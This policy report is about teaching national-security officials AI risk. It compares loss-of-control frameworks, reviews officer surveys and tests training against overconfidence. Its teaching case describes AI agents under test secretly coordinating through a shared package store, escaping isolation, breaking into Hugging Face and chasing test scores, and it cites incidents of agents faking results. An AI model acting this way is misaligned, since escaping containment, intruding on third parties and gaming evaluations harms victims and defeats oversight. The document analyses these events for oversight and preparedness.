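CNAS, IST and Apollo Research all offer frameworks that suit officials, but CNAS ranks crises by how well states can cope with them, IST ranks warning signs, and Apollo ranks the outcomes of losing control of AI. An official who confuses the frameworks could mistake a serious warning sign for a disaster, or a small loss of control for proof that there was no warning.

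Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies have used since the Cold War. An indicator is something that analysts decide to watch for, such as troops massing at a border, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Their seven indicators for loss of control are:

- scheming, or the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get round human control
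- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- taking access or resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but is wrong in new conditions
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

The authors add a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has seen any indications, and at Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and corrective measures do not work. They take no position on the current level.

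Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyber attack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

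To build the scheme, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The lowest estimate was $30 billion, so the scheme has no worked example near its $1.4 billion threshold. They also meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but used the same cost estimate for both. A system that does little damage but can't be stopped would therefore look minor on their graph, although an official might find it very alarming.

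Definitions of loss of control also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues argue that the deleted database could count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's. IST's definition is closer to the report's stricter one, because it requires that operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome.

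The European wording is more useful for approving a system, since staff can test whether they can reliably direct and stop it, but the stricter wording is better for deciding whether to alert a minister immediately.

| Framework or definition | How it would probably class the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| CNAS | Below a catastrophe, because it did not need the highest level of state response. |
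| IST | Level 1 if the test setting decides the matter; Level 4 if the concealment, the several indicators and the real victim do. |
| Apollo Research | A Deviation, unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. |
| European code of practice | Loss of control, since OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. |
| International AI Safety Report | Not loss of control, because OpenAI shut the models down. |

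These classifications are inferences, because all five texts predate the attack. Participants can reach and defend their own. The disagreement over IST's level is especially useful because the scale assumes that testing is separate from real use, but here agents under test attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

Participants should also examine CNAS's claim that AI catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China because the Communist Party is pushing AI development, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. The best-documented incident so far began in an American company. That does not refute the claim, since censorship would also keep a Chinese incident out of the public record, but officials should not assume that the danger comes only from abroad.

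### A teaching case: the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets on its website. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents with such tasks kept trying. They used a shared store of software packages as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in those systems and exposed login details they had found online.

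METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part in either.

All four failures occurred in this incident. The agents pursued a score, exceeded their authority and drew others away from their tasks. The attack also stemmed from a confident error. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built that check.

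The case works best if participants receive only the facts known on each date and write down a decision before they see the next page. No outside official appears to have had the facts before 16 July, so for the earlier dates participants can play the head of a government laboratory running a similar test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, and who knew | Decision for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared store. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and going online without permission. | Does this go to the head of security or stay with the team? |
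| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. OpenAI's responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | Stop the test and lose results, or let it run? |
| 5–7 July | The store fails. Responders discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and makes repairs, then resumes cyber tests on 7 July. | What evidence would you need before restarting? |
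| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. It does not know which model was responsible. | Whom do you warn, and do you name a suspect? |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. The public does not know. | How soon must a company tell the government? |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models as the cause. | Do you suspend the company's products on your networks? |
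| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports. | What should future contracts require? |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge fairly. By then, two weeks before the attack, the responders had linked the alarm to a message board and to movement through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But a cyber test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the responders had an innocent explanation for what they saw. Almost all participants who know the outcome will say they would have stopped the test, so there is good reason to withhold it.

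The restart of 7 July is a better example of an organisational fault. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. The next day, agents built a new one by a different method. An official in that position should ask whether the fix addresses what the agents were trying to do or only how they did it.

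On 16 July an official might well have suspected a foreign state. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of separate actions over a weekend, and the company had told law enforcement. The company considered whether the attacker had used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely available one with no restrictions, but neither explanation was right. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an AI agent of unnamed origin. An official who had publicly blamed a rival state would have had to withdraw the accusation within five days. The safer decision was to warn departments that used the site, tell them to replace their access credentials and preserve their logs, and say that the attacker was unknown.

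When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. A defence department could face the same problem, and one that cannot use Chinese models would need to approve an alternative before an emergency.

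The 21 July announcement raised the question of whether to keep using OpenAI's products. OpenAI (2026) said that both models had reduced safeguards for the test, and later added that the more capable one was never meant for release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than one per cent of the earlier rate. This is reassuring, but it is OpenAI's own finding and was not available in July. A department could reasonably have kept the models for drafting text while suspending any agents with network access.

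Switching the model off took time, which matters when officials are told "we can switch it off". OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. This took nine days even though the company wanted the models off and owned the computers. A general who depends on a supplier to shut a model down should ask to see a rehearsal.

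The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. In July OpenAI said that the agents wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Fortune (2026) also described them as looking for answers. METR, which read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's account rests on more independent evidence, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they called often unreliable, and allowed the company to remove non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's report. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, which is the most important point for an official deciding whether a foreign power was involved.

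A class may wonder whether the July attack was a freak event. Its scale was exceptional, but other agents have behaved in similar ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI called the attack an outlier and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

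### Teaching contested evidence: biology

A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested the least certain step in the biological route. Novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others without. Access to the models had no significant effect on the trial's main outcome. However, AI developers warn that newer models could help people who already have relevant skills.

An instructor can put both statements on a slide and ask whether they contradict each other. Both could be right, because the trial concerns beginners using older models and the developers' statement concerns trained biologists using newer ones. An official who hears only about the trial may conclude that the danger is imaginary, while one who hears only the warnings may think that anybody with a laptop can make a pathogen.

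Participants also need to know what "no significant effect" means. Suppose 6 of 100 people succeed without AI and 9 of 100 succeed with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, so researchers would call it not significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range usually reported with such an estimate, would run from about 4 percentage points worse with AI to 10 points better. The result would be consistent with a model that didn't help at all and with one that more than doubled the success rate. When few people succeed in either group, a trial has to be very large to tell these possibilities apart.

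The developers' warnings have a different weakness, which is that outsiders cannot check them. Companies can test their newest models before anyone else and with the safeguards off, so they may know things that outsiders do not, but they also have good reason to withhold the details. Their commercial interest could lead them to overstate or understate the risk, since a warning advertises a powerful product but also invites regulation.

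The instructor can then ask what evidence would change participants' minds. A trial with current models and trained participants would be the most relevant, though it would be harder to run safely. Officials can make some decisions without waiting for that trial. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes sense against both skilled and unskilled attackers, with or without AI. The case for a burdensome new restriction on AI models depends much more on how much the models help attackers. The class can discuss all of this without learning laboratory methods.

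### The dispute over teaching worst cases

Critics object that lessons on catastrophe make remote dangers seem likely and take time from present ones. The concern is reasonable because a vivid story about extinction is easier to remember than an error rate, and a general who leaves a course thinking about rogue superintelligence may pay less attention to the faulty software awaiting approval that week. Even CNAS warns against fixating on worst cases, and Stix and colleagues fear that calling every malfunction a loss of control is "crying wolf" and will make people sceptical of real cases.

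The usual reply is that planning for rare, severe events is part of a senior official's job. Armed forces prepare for nuclear attack without expecting one this year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their warning levels to DEFCON, the US scale of military readiness, and argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because its five per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and has no time limit. Five per cent over ten years is about 0.5 per cent a year, but over a century it is about 0.05 per cent a year. An official who has to divide a budget between AI, pandemics and missile defence needs to know which period is meant. The reply justifies giving the subject some time but does not support any particular probability, and an instructor who offers one should say where it came from.

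The complaint about crowding out is weaker when lessons on present failures and lessons on loss of control lead to the same actions, as they often do. Tight permissions, independent logs and a rehearsed shutdown protect against a coding assistant that deletes a database today, and would also help against a much more capable system. An instructor can use the Hugging Face case to teach both subjects in the same hour. CNAS adds that catastrophic risks can be neglected too, because they tend to get lost between debates about bias and debates about extinction.

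In a three-day course, time spent on human extinction leaves less for learning to read a test report, and most of what a commander can do to prevent extinction would also prevent a smaller disaster. Most of the course should therefore cover the four failures and disasters that a state could still contain, with a short, candid session on the extreme cases. Neither CNAS nor Stix and colleagues measured how such lessons change officials' priorities. A course could begin to find out by asking participants, before and after, to divide a fixed budget among present and remote AI risks and explain their choices.

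## What surveys show about officials' knowledge and views of AI

Surveys of officers and national-security specialists show how far they trust AI and what limits they want on it, but not what they know about it. The best evidence on serving officers dates from October 2023, before any of today's models existed. The main recent survey on catastrophic risk reached 111 people, most of whom already worked on AI, so it is a poor guide to a typical general's views.

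### War-college officers and military AI

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who now teaches at the US Army War College, ran two survey experiments with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from these students, but many were still majors, lieutenant colonels, or their naval equivalents.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which each officer read nine invented scenarios. Each scenario began with the US Army using a new AI-based technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The survey software then randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved. After each scenario, officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).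 *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko gave no response rate and warned that the sample does not represent the US military or either service.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

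Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average trust for several features was about 0.65, or about 3.6 on the original scale, above the midpoint of 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which features officers care about than of whether they distrust AI. Lushenko also applies the results to strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe a technology that soldiers use in battle. He argues that officers weigh similar factors at every level of war, but this experiment did not test that.

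The other experiment, in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, varied whether AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A baseline group was told neither. Trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, officers supported adopting the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare against their own preferences.

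He also found that officers with more education trusted military AI less. Education was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that teaching makes officers more cautious. Officers who choose further study may have been more sceptical to begin with.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the nine-scenario survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted AI more than their future commanders did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The difference could come from age, experience or what each group had learned about targeting errors.

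All of these answers predate the AI agents that commanders now have to approve. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial AI systems passed the college's oral examination for its students in early 2026. Officers' overall trust may have changed a lot since 2023. The findings on precision and human control may be less out of date, because the scenarios told officers how the system performed instead of leaving them to guess.

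### The AI Risk Barometer

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which devised the warning levels for loss of control, launched a survey project called the AI Risk Barometer in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, partnered on the project and supported it. According to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the project would study how much risk policymakers are willing to accept, and their views on timelines and a catastrophic loss of control.

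*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by IST. IST invited 350 people, whom it found through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered each $150 to answer more than 70 questions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 of them (32 per cent) completed the survey. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, including retired generals and former under secretaries. About 16 had worked in or for Congress, too few to describe the views of legislators or their staff.

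The table gives some of the questions in shortened form.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields? | Median 2032; 80 per cent of respondents expected it by 2035. |
| Will reliable warning signs come first? | 39 per cent were confident and 39 per cent sceptical. |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 per cent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. |
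| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more; most gave lower figures. |
| Should the balance favour speed or safety? | 38 per cent chose a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. |
| Must humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96 per cent agreed. |

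Most respondents put the probability of a catastrophe below 10 per cent, even though that question covered a longer period, so the 33 per cent figure is not their estimate of the chance of disaster. Many must therefore have had in mind a loss of control that people would survive and perhaps reverse. Some of the wide spread probably comes from different definitions, since one respondent might count an agent that ignores its operators for a day and another might not.

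The survey closed on 15 July, one day before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Respondents could not have considered that attack or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If IST asked the same people the same questions now, it could learn how far the attack and the newer models had changed their minds.

The Institute for Security and Technology's most prominent claim is that "a majority of national security experts" place the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the 2026 press release for the survey). That majority is 34 people, or 61 per cent of the 56 who gave concrete answers to both relevant questions, but only 31 per cent of all respondents.

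Respondents also chose ranges instead of exact numbers, so someone who thought the risk was 2 per cent and would accept 4 per cent could have chosen the same range for both questions. IST would have counted that person as "at" the limit. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both. The other 25, or 45 per cent of the 56, clearly put the risk above their own limit.

The biggest limitation is that most participants were already involved with AI. Some 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it cannot correct for inviting people who are unusually interested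 in the subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also note that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top.

Some surveys of officers are much smaller. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* used answers about peacetime work from 11 infantry and 5 artillery officers recruited on LinkedIn. Only two artillery officers answered about wartime, so one changed answer could turn agreement into an even split.

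### Knowledge, confidence and preference

Surveys often mix officials' knowledge of AI, their confidence in that knowledge and their preferences, which a course needs to keep apart. Asking officials whether a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours means that a model can work alone for 16 hours tests their knowledge, and the correct answer is no. Asking them to rate their understanding of AI agents from 1 to 5 measures their confidence. Asking whether an agent should be able to delete files without approval partly measures their preferences. Some researchers do separate them. For example, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study across nine countries, measured knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience separately from trust.

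Most respondents to the Barometer said they were familiar with advanced AI concepts and used AI tools at least several times a week. The Barometer measured familiarity by self-report, and someone could truthfully give both answers and still misread a test result.

A few of the Barometer's questions come close to testing knowledge, because evidence can settle them. 87 per cent of respondents correctly agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources. Of the 42 people who answered the optional section on cybersecurity, 92 per cent thought that current agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and the attack on Hugging Face supports that view.

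IST asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI. These years have to come in order, since an event cannot have a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2035 and a 50 per cent chance by 2032. Seventeen respondents gave years that were out of order and two more gave them exactly in reverse, which together is about one in six of a group that works on AI risk professionally. Some probably misread the form, and the mistake is better evidence of how they handle probabilities than of what they know about AI. It is still a good reason for a course to have participants practise reading forecasts before asking them to judge one.

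Other questions have no agreed answer, so officials' responses can't be marked right or wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. If an official's estimate of that likelihood falls from 60 to 20 per cent during a course, the change alone doesn't show whether the official learned something or was misled. It would be more useful to ask officials what evidence they base their estimates on and what would change them.

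In their written comments, Barometer respondents often said that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government cannot check suppliers' claims itself. Specialists tend to think that everyone else is behind, so these comments are weak evidence of what those officials know. They are more useful for deciding what to teach, beginning with how to question a supplier's tests. A separate experiment with 1,894 national-security officials compared their confidence with how often they were right.

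Stated trust in AI also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do, yet often accept a chatbot's wrong answers. An officer who reports distrust of AI in a survey may likewise follow its advice when time is short.

### Feedback from the courses themselves

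Most public feedback on executive courses is praise from participants whom the organisers chose to quote, and organisers have little reason to publicise criticism. Schehl's article quotes two generals who praised the Pentagon's first executive course, out of about two dozen participants. It also quotes Mathias Kolsch, who led the Naval Postgraduate School's work on the course and called the relevance of its content "exceptional". Schehl mentions "positive feedback" but gives no ratings and doesn't say how many feedback forms were completed.

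Under its 2020 education strategy, the Pentagon planned to test participants before and after each programme, but no scores from the senior leaders' course appear to be public. Without test scores, an organiser might ask participants to rate their own knowledge before and after a course. The invented figures below show how these ratings can mislead. Four officials rate their knowledge of AI from 1 to 10 and take a ten-question test, both before and after a course. The second test has new questions of equal difficulty.

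| Official | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The average self-rating rises by three points, but the average test score does not change. An organiser who collected only the ratings would report that the course had been very successful.

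This can happen because participants change their idea of what it means to know the subject. Official A may have arrived believing that understanding AI requires the ability to write code, and so rated their own knowledge a 3. A speaker then explained that leaders only need to ask good questions, and A chose a 7 without having learned how to ask them. Self-ratings can also fall as knowledge grows. An official who thinks of AI as a chatbot may start at 8, discover how much there is to know about agents and testing, and finish at 5 despite doing much better on the test. An evaluator who looked only at self-ratings would conclude that the course had taught this official little.

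Participants also want to please their hosts. They have spent three days with the teachers, who may hand out the forms in person, and a low rating can seem rude. Lushenko expects the desire to give socially acceptable answers to be strong in the military, because leaders set norms that their subordinates follow. When the Pentagon's leadership is pressing for faster adoption of AI, an officer may hesitate to write that a course on it was a waste of time. Anonymous forms help, but in a class of 25 a comment may still identify its writer, for example if it mentions submarines and only one participant is a submariner.

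Officials who choose to attend are often already interested in AI. They may learn more than a reluctant colleague would, or less if they already know most of the material, so their ratings are a poor guide to how the course would work if the department made it compulsory. The same problem arises when only some participants return the feedback form. If 15 of 30 respond and 14 of them are satisfied, the organiser can advertise 93 per cent satisfaction while knowing the views of only half the class.

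### What organisers can use surveys for

Surveys are most useful before a course begins. An organiser who learns that 20 of 25 participants have never watched an AI agent work can start with a demonstration. If most participants confuse a model's running time with its time horizon, the organiser can plan an exercise on the difference. The middle half of the Barometer's answers on loss of control ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, so it would be misleading to present any single probability as the consensus of the national-security community.

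None of these surveys tracked officials' later decisions, so they cannot show whether a course changed any. Changes in attitude are a poor substitute for that evidence. In Lushenko's results on tactical AI, officers supported systems they did not fully trust. A general could therefore trust an AI agent less after a course and still be willing to approve it, especially if superiors count how many systems each command adopts.

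## Controlled experiments on training officials

Two minutes of training made national-security officials less overconfident for the rest of a survey, and a 45-minute session changed what Brazilian mayors did more than a year later. No published experiment appears to have tested teaching about AI on senior security officials. The closest evidence, from members of the public and army cadets, raises the possibility that people who learn a little about AI rely on it more than people who know almost nothing.

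A controlled experiment compares people who received training with similar people who did not. In the best experiments, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups differ in ability, rank and interest only by chance. Feedback forms do not allow this comparison, because everyone who fills one in has taken the course.

### Overconfidence at four defence colleges

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has collected the largest public set of probability judgements by national-security officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgements that 1,894 officials made between 2015 and 2023. The officials were in 19 classes at the US National War College, NATO's defence college in Rome, Canada's armed forces staff college, and Norway's military intelligence school. About three-quarters were serving military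 personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at a college of this kind, so the sample closely resembles the audience for executive courses on AI. In most classes more than 90 per cent of students took part, so the results do not reflect only the keenest students.

For each of 30 to 40 statements, each official estimated the chance that it was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

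Statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

Seniority doesn't seem to have helped either. When 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one War College class, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Of the outcomes they rated 80 per cent likely, 75 per cent came true, compared with 55 per cent for the officials. But the volunteers answered different questions, so some of the gap may be due to the officials' statements being harder.

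Officials were also more inclined to believe a false statement than to doubt a true one. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent. A general deciding whether to approve an AI agent could therefore ask one adviser how likely it is to work safely and another how likely it is not to, and check whether the answers add up to about 100 per cent.

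These were quick answers to a survey, and a department would put more work into a real decision. Friedman replies that first impressions tend to anchor later analysis and that officials often have to decide under time pressure.

### The cost of saying 90 per cent

Friedman scored accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose an official rates 100 statements at 90 per cent and 57 of them are true. Each true statement costs (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each false one costs (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The average is:

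0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

If the official had said 57 per cent each time, the average would have been:

0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245

More generally, if an official gives the probability p to statements of which a share q are true, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part arises because the official cannot tell which of the statements are false. The second part is the penalty for misplaced confidence, and in this example it accounts for 0.109 of the 0.354. Because the penalty is a square, a modest correction from 90 per cent to 80 cuts it by about half.

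Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.250, and a higher score is worse. The average official in the study scored 0.280, and 68 per cent did worse than 0.250. The officials knew something about the subjects, because the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

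But caution alone can improve a score only so far. An official who can sort statements into a group that is 80 per cent true and another that is 20 per cent true, and who gives those probabilities, scores 0.160. Reaching that score requires knowledge of the subject, which for a course on AI means knowing which claims about a system tend to hold up.

### What two minutes of training achieved

Friedman added an experiment to the survey for 1,332 officials. A randomly chosen 689 read a short text at the start, and the other 643 did not. The text explained that officials in earlier classes had been systematically overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. It included a graph of the earlier officials' estimates against the truth. Officials who received the text spent an average of two minutes on it.

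Those who read the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation and very unlikely to be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained official did better than about 60 per cent of the untrained ones. The effect was similar for men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and foreigners.

Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the improvement to officials making more cautious estimates. The average distance between their estimates and 50 per cent fell from 28 points to 23, equivalent to moving an estimate from 78 per cent to 73. The trained officials' average score was still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to every question.

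Nobody retested the officials, because the colleges could spare them for only one survey. The trained group therefore answered the questions immediately after reading advice on how to answer them. Friedman acknowledges that repeated surveys would be needed to tell a lasting skill from a passing reminder. Two longer programmes he cites give grounds for hope. A one-hour online course improved the forecasts of Good Judgment Project volunteers, and a set of six videos made intelligence analysts more accurate.

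General advice to be less certain also helps only people who are already too certain. Friedman notes that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East were underconfident, and the same two-minute text might have made those analysts worse. The statements in his study also covered military, economic and political affairs, and an official could become more careful about defence budgets and still be sure that a supplier's AI agent is safe.

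### Partial knowledge and reliance on AI

Training that makes officials doubt themselves could have the unwelcome side effect of making them rely more on AI advice. In the nine-country experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, people who had done badly in practice changed their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Taking more advice is sensible for someone bad at a task, provided that the advice is good. Nobody appears to have checked whether officials who learn that they are overconfident then rely more on AI.

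Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

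Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining two quiz questions, exposure to AI through news and acquaintances, and experience with programming and AI applications. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They explain the peak as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to feel they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

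These percentages measure reliance on AI, including by people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't show how much trust was misplaced. The separate results on accuracy are a more direct measure of decision quality. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. That fits the idea that people with only some knowledge of AI trust it in the wrong places, but this result alone doesn't establish it.

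The finding matters because a three-day course can take a beginner to the middle of the range but hardly to the top, where people are likely to have written programs themselves. Suppose one general arrives knowing almost nothing about AI and another with about as much background as an average member of the public, which is roughly where reliance peaked. If the curve described the effect of teaching, the first might leave more inclined to follow AI advice and the second less inclined. The class average might not change, and the organiser would conclude that the course had done neither harm nor good.

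But the curve compares different people at one moment, and Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anybody about AI. People who learned to program may have been more careful before they started. Others may have read about AI because they already liked using it, in which case their reliance came before their familiarity. A course also teaches chosen material, perhaps including how AI fails, while the background score includes having heard about AI from a friend.

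The statistics add some uncertainty. The curve can bend only once because its equation uses the background score and its square. The estimate for the most knowledgeable participants is also uncertain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The unadjusted averages rise and fall in a similar way, which makes the pattern more believable but doesn't show what causes it.

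### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the aircraft task with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public group. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

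Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. This kind of selective trust would be a good goal for a course, but the cadets only had to read that the adviser was well tested. A general would have to find out what the tests covered, which is harder.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think that training probably explains the difference, but concede they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who can recognise the aircraft need advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures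 are a rough measure of skill. The public data were also collected three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

After the researchers controlled for who was a cadet, a person's AI background did not predict how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against the explanation that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. But the analysis looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall, like the one in the nine-country data.

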